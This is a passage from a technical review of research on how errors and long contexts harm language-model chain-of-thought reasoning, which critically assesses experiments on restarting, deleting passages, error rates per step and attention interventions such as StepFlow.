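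In their next experiment, they introduced the error themselves. They took the write-up of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and inserted the rest as the first step of a new trace. In a second version, they also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. In both versions, they then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

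Length can't explain these gaps, because the two versions are almost equally long. But the correct version nearly reveals the answer, so each gap combines the help from a correct solution with the harm from a wrong one. Running the same problems with no inserted step would show how large each effect is.

The loss was much smaller when Liao and colleagues compared a bad first step with no step at all. They collected 53 competition problems and, for each, a first step from which two R1 distillations had failed to reach the right answer. Most of the eight models they tested lost 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, or about two to six problems, when they had to continue from that step, but Qwen3-235B lost none.

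These first steps averaged 1,355 tokens, and Liao and colleagues did not compare them with a neutral passage of that length, so even this modest loss can't be attributed purely to errors. They selected the steps by their outcomes and identified the actual mistake in only two, so some of the others may have been incomplete rather than wrong.

An early error also has more steps left to affect. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that 33.5% of errors early in the chain propagated, compared with 27.4% in the middle and 22.5% near the end. But among errors with only three or four steps remaining, the corresponding rates were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, with no steady decline. The late errors in that group came largely from short chains on harder tasks, and difficulty mattered more than position.

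*FoE* (2026) describes errors as a family tree in which each error reuses a wrong value or assumption from an earlier one. If the model fixes a later error but not the original, the original keeps producing new ones. Correcting the original prevents most of this growth. A long context could make the original error harder to catch, since *Reasoning Shift* found that self-checking is weaker under long inputs. The damage would then come from both the error and the context length.

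### Restarting before the mistake

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, tried to locate these original errors and restart the reasoning before them. They define a trap as the earliest wrong commitment that severely restricts the rest of the reasoning, such as an unjustified assumption about a geometric figure. They report traps in 89% of 484 failures by four models with 4 to 120 billion parameters.

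That percentage is weak evidence of how often an error makes a trace fail by staying in the context. The language model that labelled the traces knew the correct answer and was told to identify exactly one trap, although it could report none. Almost any failed solution contains an earliest serious mistake that could be labelled as the trap. Two annotators agreed with the labels in 93% of a sample of 100, which supports the labels but doesn't show that the mistakes were hard to recover from.

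Many traces recovered from a trap. On 200 problems that three of the four models solved, 313 traces contained a trap. With one trace per model, at most 200 traces on those problems ended with a wrong answer, so at least 113 of the traces with a trap ended with the right one.

Chen and colleagues then cut traces at different points and generated new continuations. The table shows how often these reached the right answer.

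| Model size | Cut at the trap | Cut at a later attempt to check or repair | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 billion | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the error worked better than letting the model try again with the error still in its context. But cutting the context at the trap also leaves it shorter than cutting it at a later repair attempt, so we would expect the same advantage from long-context degradation.

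Chen and colleagues come closer to a control by comparing targeted cuts with fixed ones. They trained a small model to predict where the trap was and whether a restart was worthwhile. Using its predictions raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 54.0% to 56.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 71.5% to 73.9% for gpt-oss-20b. When they instead cut traces 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, the 4-billion-parameter model scored between 52.7% and 54.1%, no real improvement. Gpt-oss-20b scored between 72.6% and 73.1%, so restarting from an arbitrary point gave it about half to two-thirds of the gain. The control is only partial because the fixed cuts did not remove the same number of tokens as the targeted ones.

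The targeted restarts did not help gpt-oss-120b, which averaged 79.2% over five benchmarks with them and 80.6% with ordinary sampling. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model's reasoning is often nearly right, so restarting it can throw away useful work.

### Deleting part of a trace

Restarting discards everything after the error, while deletion removes selected passages and keeps what follows. Deletion still shortens the trace, however. An experimenter can check whether the shortening matters by deleting an equal number of harmless tokens from another copy of the trace.

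Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model answers correctly in 50% of continuations from the full trace and in 60% after an error is deleted. If deleting an equally long harmless passage instead also raises accuracy to 60%, the length was the problem, but if accuracy stays at 50%, the error was. The 50% baseline must also come from newly generated continuations, because some failed attempts would succeed on a second try without any deletion.

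Sinha and colleagues tried a simple form of deletion, showing the model only the most recent turns of the running sum. Gemma 3 12B became more accurate as they reduced the number of visible turns. They did not compare this with deleting the same number of correct turns, so the improvement could come from fewer errors or from fewer tokens. The deletion also removed nothing the task required, because each new total depends only on the dictionary, the latest total and the latest word. Most reasoning problems depend on more of the earlier steps.

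#### Min-Seek

Min-Seek, the method from *Thinking Long, but Short*, deletes thoughts during forced continuation, where each inserted "Wait" starts a new thought. It keeps the prompt, the first thought and the shortest later thought so far in the key-value cache, and deletes the others. The researchers chose this rule because long thoughts are more often wrong.

Attention also depends on each token's position number. In an ordinary cache, the retained text would keep its old numbers, with large gaps between passages. Min-Seek stores the keys without positions and renumbers the remaining tokens consecutively before each new thought. The prompt's position numbers therefore stay close to those of the new reasoning, however much the model has written.

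The researchers tested two distillations of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. They divided each score by the model's accuracy without forced continuation, so 1 means no change. Ordinary forced continuation peaked at 1.069 for the smaller model and 1.090 for the larger one, both with a limit of two extra thoughts. With a limit of 100 or more, Min-Seek settled at 1.137 for the smaller model and just over 1.095 for the larger one.

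For the larger model, the advantage over the best result from forced continuation is tiny. The researchers generated only one answer per question and weighted every benchmark equally, including AIME, which has 30 problems. If a model normally solves nine of them, one more correct answer raises the five-benchmark average by about 0.02.

The stability at high limits is also less impressive than it looks, because many runs probably reached the token limit before the limit on thoughts. Generation stopped adding thoughts after about 33,000 tokens, so 100 thoughts would fit only if they averaged fewer than 330 tokens each. Raising the limit on thoughts from 100 to infinity would have changed nothing in runs that reached the token limit first.

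The paper has no condition that deletes an equal number of harmless tokens, or that keeps a random or long thought instead of the shortest one. The improvement could therefore come from removing errors, shortening the context or keeping the prompt nearby. Min-Seek always keeps the first thought, so an error there stays in the context, and Liao and colleagues consider errors at that stage the most damaging. Mistakes from deleted thoughts could also persist through the retained cache entries, which the researchers rely on to carry useful ideas forward.

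#### Learned deletion

In *Free()*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that lets a model choose what to delete from its own reasoning trace. After every 5,000 tokens, the add-on reads the trace and marks useless passages by their opening and closing words. A program then deletes them and recomputes the cache for everything after the cut, so that cached values computed from the deleted text are not reused.

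To create training examples, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose deletions in 1,000 mathematical traces. They generated eight continuations with and without each deletion, and kept the deletions that did not lower accuracy. The table shows average accuracy on six difficult benchmarks with the resulting system, Free()LM, and when Gemini chose the deletions directly.

| Model | No deletion | Gemini chooses | Free()LM |
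|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 45.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 57.5% | 60.1% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 70.5% |

The effect on accuracy depends on what the system deletes. Two other methods removed tokens according to their attention scores and lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B to 42.1% and 37.7%, often by sending it into repetitive loops. Shortening the context is not enough to improve accuracy. But these methods damaged the chain of reasoning, so their results don't show what would happen if a program deleted whole, harmless passages of the same total length. Zheng and colleagues report no such test. Free()LM targets redundant text in general, including repeated checks and finished calculations, so its gains don't measure the harm done by errors.

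Deletion also gives a model more room to finish. Qwen3-8B had a context window of 32,000 tokens, and 31 of the 480 AIME traces in the researchers' initial sample reached it. That is 6.5% of the traces, while Free()LM raised accuracy on AIME by 3.3 points. If half of the traces that ran out of room had instead ended with the right answer, that alone would produce the gain. (Most of the 31 were already stuck in a loop, so more room without deletion might not have helped them.)

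The largest reported effect is on very long traces. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, Qwen3-235B failed every question on which its ordinary response exceeded 80,000 tokens. With Free()LM, accuracy on these questions was about 50% according to the paper's abstract, but 28% according to its conclusion. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. They also selected the questions by the length of the ordinary response, which favours attempts that had gone badly, so running the ordinary model again might have produced some of the same recovery.

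#### Removing abandoned branches

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* has the deletion experiment that most directly targets failed search. The researchers removed abandoned branches from incorrect traces and report that accuracy rose substantially. They conclude that a failed branch continues to bias a model's reasoning after the model abandons it.

They also sampled 64 traces per question and selected the one with the smallest share of failed steps, which raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 10%. They present this as causal evidence, but selection doesn't change any of the traces, so it would work just as well if failed steps were only a symptom of flawed reasoning.

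The editing experiment is better evidence because it changes what the model reads. But accuracy on traces that were already incorrect can only rise, and removing a branch also shortens the trace. To show that the errors themselves do harm, the gain has to be larger than the gain from continuing the unedited trace from the same point, and larger than the gain from deleting an equally long stretch of successful steps that the model no longer needs. The paper's summary of the result mentions neither comparison.

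## Error rates per step and measurements of attention

If a long context harms reasoning, steps late in a trace should fail more often than similar steps near the start. Researchers can look for this without editing the trace by measuring each step's error rate or how strongly the step depends on earlier text.

### Constant and rising error rates

Even at a constant error rate, longer solutions are less often free of errors. If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right drops below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates. To allow for a context effect, let $\lambda_t$ be the chance that step $t$ is wrong when every earlier step was right. The probability that a solution of $N$ steps is free of errors is then

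$$S_N=\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t)$$

If a longer context makes errors more likely, $\lambda_t$ must rise with $t$ for comparable steps. Self-conditioning can't cause this rise, because $\lambda_t$ is calculated only from traces with no earlier errors.

A simple plot of error rate against position includes traces that have already gone wrong, so the error rate can rise from self-conditioning alone. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this case. If clean steps fail at a constant rate $q$ and each earlier error adds $c$ to the chance of failure, step $t$ fails at a rate of about $q(1+c)^{t-1}$.

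The steps compared also have to be alike. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate at a few key tokens, while the rest are almost always right. If so, a passage with many key tokens would contain more errors wherever it appeared in the trace. Tasks can differ even more. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 38.1% of late errors with three or four steps remaining propagated on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 4.8% did on GSM8K.

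Repeating one operation keeps the steps alike. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to replace every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. Other tasks were adding long numbers and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are small matrices from quantum mechanics. An answer counted only if it was entirely correct. None of the 19 accuracy curves fitted a constant error rate. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed at lengths between 7 and 344 positions, depending on the model and task.

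A single wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong, so any further errors it causes in the same string can't explain this collapse. However, each prompt contained ten problems, so mistakes in the first answers could have affected later ones. Hou and colleagues compared whole strings of different lengths, not positions within a string, so the error rate in a long string may be higher from the first letter. They rule out limited context length because the strings fit easily in the models' context windows, but a model can use its context poorly long before the window is full.

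### The Deterministic Horizon

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to attribute a rising error rate to attention. It tests twelve models on tasks that require exact state tracking, where one wrong step can ruin the result. In the main task, the model turns one ordering of a list into another by swapping neighbouring elements, and writes out the list after each swap. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranges from 1 to 60. Other tasks involve simulating simple automata, modular arithmetic, logic circuits and Python programs, and three use problems from software, web and database benchmarks.

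The Deterministic Horizon is the depth at which accuracy falls to 50%. On the permutation puzzles, it ranged from 19 swaps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. The models solved 17% to 42% of problems deeper than 20 swaps by reasoning alone, and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact solver.

Guo and colleagues model the error rate at step $d$ as

$$\epsilon(d)=\epsilon_0+\gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\mathrm{eff}}}$$

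where $\epsilon_0$ is a baseline rate and $\gamma$ sets how fast errors increase. $L_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which attention is supposed to keep a usable record of the state. They set it to 150 by assumption, because the data determine only the ratio $\gamma/L_{\mathrm{eff}}$. Adding up the error rates over $m$ steps gives an upper bound on the chance of an error-free trace:

$$P\le\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0-\frac{\gamma\,m(m+1)}{2L_{\mathrm{eff}}}\right)$$

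For GPT-4o, the fitted values are $\epsilon_0=0.02$ and $\gamma/L_{\mathrm{eff}}=0.001$. At 22 steps, the exponent is $-0.44-0.253$, so the bound is 50%. The table compares this bound with those for two constant error rates, using the same exponential approximation.

| Steps | Error rate at that step, rising model | Rising rate | Constant 2% | Constant 3.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0% | 77% | 82% | 73% |
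| 22 | 4.2% | 50% | 64% | 50% |
| 40 | 6.0% | 20% | 45% | 28% |
| 55 | 7.5% | 7% | 33% | 18% |

The gap between 20% and 45% at 40 steps overstates the evidence for a rising error rate, because it assumes a constant rate of 2%. A constant rate of 3.15% also gives 50% accuracy at 22 steps, and it predicts 28% at 40. Only the shape of the curve can distinguish a rising rate from a constant one, and GPT-4o's curve fits a rising rate better. The model solved 6.6% of the puzzles deeper than 50 swaps, close to the 7% in the rising column and well below the 18% in the last column. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles also rejected a constant rate.

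### Later steps or harder steps

Deeper puzzles also had longer lists. A list of 8 elements never needs more than 28 swaps, so the deepest problems used 12 or 16 elements, and the model had to copy more elements correctly at each step. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two tasks in which state size was controlled, where GPT-4o had horizons of 21 and 23 steps. However, a horizon is only one point on a curve, and a constant error rate of 3.3% would also produce a horizon of 21. The test that rejected a constant rate used only the permutation puzzles.

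The number of steps may also grow faster than the depth, because the model can take a longer route than necessary. In a sample of failed traces, circular reasoning accounted for 5% of failures on the shallowest problems and 14% on those deeper than 40. If detours grow with depth, this failure of search would make accuracy fall faster than a constant error rate per unit of depth predicts, even if each step stays as reliable as before.

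Difficulty is central to a rival account by Wu, Wang and colleagues in *When More Is Less* (2026). They explain the inverted U, in which accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, by errors whose rate depends on the difficulty of each subtask. In the simplified form that Guo and colleagues quote, the error per step is

$$E=\frac{T}{NM}$$

where $T$ is the difficulty of the task, $N$ the number of steps and $M$ the capability of the model. The position of a step makes no difference. More steps make each one easier, and with this formula alone a longer chain would never do worse. Accuracy turns down once every step also carries a fixed risk, such as a copying slip.

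Accuracy can follow an inverted U as the number of steps grows, even without a context effect. With invented values of 0.5 for $T/M$ and 0.5% for the fixed risk, accuracy rises from 50% with one step to 58% with five, then falls to 37% with 100. Doubling the model's capability reduces the best length from five steps to three.

Some other results fit the difficulty account. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that the best reasoning length for three small Qwen2.5 models was longer on competition mathematics than on easier grade-school arithmetic. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts that the best length is shorter for more capable models, and cites experiments by Wu, Wang and colleagues that match this prediction. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at some reasoning length on a range of logic and state-tracking tasks, but a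 peak alone is compatible with either account.

Guo and colleagues tried to decide between the accounts by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length. They reasoned that if subtask difficulty were the cause, fine-tuning should raise accuracy by at least 5 points. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, which they interpret as evidence of a limit set by the architecture. However, they chose the 5-point threshold themselves, and results from one 8-billion-parameter model can't establish a limit for other models.

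The pattern of gains is also hard to reconcile with their error model. On puzzles of up to 10 swaps, training raised accuracy from 86.5% to 92.7%. If it had done so by making every step more reliable, the same improvement per step would have raised accuracy on puzzles of 21 to 30 swaps from 27.7% to about 38%, but accuracy rose only to 29.3%. Training may have mostly fixed failures that occur once per problem, such as a badly formatted answer. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about errors per step.

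### Evidence that attention is responsible

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the size of the context window matters by reducing Llama-3.3-70B's window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000. The model's horizon was 28 steps at every window size except the smallest, where it was 27. But its traces on these puzzles averaged only 1,423 tokens, so a limit of 8,000 would have removed almost nothing. The result therefore shows only that unused space in the window has little effect.

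The horizon of 28 is doubtful. If the model's accuracy had followed the error model and crossed 50% at 28 steps, it should have averaged about 37% or more on puzzles deeper than 20. The reported average is 24.6%, which is lower than GPT-4o's 28.3%, even though GPT-4o had a shorter horizon of 22.

A better test would shorten the context. In these puzzles the next swap depends only on the current list and the target, so the model could be shown just those at each step instead of the whole trace. If step 40 then became as reliable as step one, the earlier text was causing the extra errors.

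The proposed mechanism is that attention spreads out as the trace grows. Guo and colleagues measured this with entropy,

$$\mathcal{H}_t=-\sum_i a_{t,i}\log_2 a_{t,i}$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $i$. Entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one token and increases as it spreads. A typical value of 4.2 bits corresponds to an even spread over about 18 tokens. In five open-weight models, entropy increased by at least 0.023 bits per step, which would widen the spread to about 35 tokens after 40 steps.

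By their calculation, this increase accounts for about 11% of the growth in errors that the model requires. They attribute the other 89% to an unmeasured decline in attention to the tokens that record the state. Attention entropy and accuracy had a correlation of about −0.7, but both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Entropy also rises somewhat automatically, because a longer context has more tokens for attention to spread over. It would be more informative to compare traces at the same step of equally difficult problems and check whether those with higher entropy fail more often.

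Earlier mistakes could also contribute to the rising rate. In these traces, 8.9% of steps were wrong after a wrong step, compared with 3.1% after a correct one. That gap could reflect self-conditioning or problems that were hard throughout. If any single error made the final answer wrong, further errors wouldn't affect the accuracy curve. If models sometimes recover, clusters of errors in long traces can make recovery less likely and bend the curve. Guo and colleagues fitted their rates to final accuracy, which can't distinguish these possibilities. Measuring how often the first error occurs at each step, among traces that were correct until then, would separate them.

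### How strongly a step depends on earlier steps

Attention weights show where a model looks, but a token can receive a lot of attention and have little effect on the output. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, therefore multiplied each weight by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the model's prediction. In each layer, the influence of token $k$ on token $t$ is

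$$I_{t\leftarrow k}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|A^{(h)}_{t,k}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_t}{\partial A^{(h)}_{t,k}}\right|$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $A^{(h)}_{t,k}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the negative log-probability of the token the model wrote. They scaled the influences on each token to add up to one, then averaged them over whole steps. The result, which they call Step-Saliency, is a map of how much each step depends on the question and on each earlier step.

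Correct and wrong traces for the same prompts differed in both the first and last layers of the network. In the first layers, steps in wrong traces depended mainly on themselves and their neighbours, and much less on the question and early reasoning. In the last layers, the influence of the reasoning faded in all traces but faster in wrong ones, so the final write-up depended mostly on itself and the last few steps.

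These differences could partly be a side effect of length, because a longer trace dilutes influence just as it dilutes attention. If influence were spread evenly, a 200-token question would receive 10% of it at position 2,000 but 1.25% at position 16,000. Wrong traces tend to be longer, and Xu and colleagues don't report matching traces by length. Dilution wouldn't explain why steps in wrong traces depended more on themselves, but a trace with shorter steps would score higher on that measure because it averages over the tokens in a step.

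### An intervention on attention

Xu and colleagues also changed how information flows while the model reasons, using a method called StepFlow. In the first quarter of the layers, StepFlow sets a minimum share of attention for the question while the model reasons, and for the reasoning while the model writes the final answer. The minimum is at most 15%. For a 200-token question after 16,000 tokens of reasoning, it would be 11%, about nine times what the question would get if attention were spread evenly across all tokens. In the last quarter of the layers, StepFlow adds a small trace of the previous step's internal state at the start of each new step.

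Accuracy rose for every model on all six benchmarks. The table shows three of them.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7 billion | 54.0% → 62.5% | 39.2% → 43.8% | 49.1% → 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 14 billion | 69.7% → 72.1% | 50.2% → 57.7% | 59.1% → 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 32 billion | 72.6% → 74.5% | 54.9% → 66.7% | 62.1% → 64.5% |
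| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 63.4% → 66.0% | 62.0% → 69.2% | 65.2% → 70.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% → 57.3% | 40.0% → 48.0% | 58.1% → 63.3% |

The AIME gains are less precise than they look. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, Xu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 58% to 66% without StepFlow. That is about the width expected from 480 independent answers, but the answers were not independent, because the model answered each of 30 problems 16 times. The 32-billion-parameter model gained almost 12 points on one year's competition and 2 on the other.

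The first part of StepFlow strengthens links to distant text, while the second carries over information only from the previous step. The two parts helped about equally when tested separately on gpt-oss-20b. On AIME 2025, the first raised accuracy by 2.5 points, the second by 2.0, and both together by 7.2. So the combined gain doesn't measure the harm from attending too little to the question.

A control with randomly placed step boundaries shows that the second part depends on real steps. In this control, gpt-oss-20b scored 66.8% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as the 66.7% it scored with the first part alone.

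Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on easy programming problems and by about 14 on medium and hard ones. Larger gains on harder problems would be expected if they require longer chains, but the model already solved 90% of the easy problems, which left less room for improvement. The odds of a correct solution rose 1.6-fold on easy problems, 2.2-fold on medium and 1.8-fold on hard, so by this measure the improvement did not increase steadily with difficulty.

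### Weak links to the question as cause or symptom

Weak attention to the question could cause a wrong answer, as when a model loses track of a condition and violates it 5,000 tokens later, but it could also result from reasoning that has already failed. A model that misreads the question at the start and works from that misreading has little need to attend to the original wording. A model that is stuck writes one correction after another, each depending mainly on the text just before it. In both cases, the measurement would show weak links to the question even though the weak links did not cause the failure. The same ambiguity affects the attention shares that Golikov and colleagues measured when models solved several problems in sequence.

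StepFlow is better evidence than a comparison of traces because it changes the model's attention and accuracy improves. But this doesn't prove that a loss of attention to the question caused the errors, since drawing attention back to it might also help a model that went wrong for another reason. Xu and colleagues call the causal link suggestive.

The StepFlow paper's strongest argument is that the method mostly corrects errors in using earlier information. Of the AIME failures it fixed, 72% involved a forgotten premise or an intermediate result that the model carried forward wrongly, and only 10% to 14% were conceptual mistakes. However, these are shares of the corrected errors. If forgotten premises and wrongly carried results also made up 72% of the errors that StepFlow left uncorrected, it would be correcting them at the same rate as other errors.

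Some traces also fail when the links between their steps are intact. In one AIME problem, the model dropped an absolute value in its third step and built the rest of its solution on the mistake. StepFlow preserved the connection between the steps, which also preserved the error.

The order of events would help separate cause from symptom. In traces of equal length, weakening dependence on the question could be a cause of errors if it starts before the first wrong step, but is more likely a symptom if it starts only afterwards. An experimenter could also reverse the intervention by taking traces that are still correct, reducing their attention to the question to the level found in wrong ones, and measuring how many then fail.
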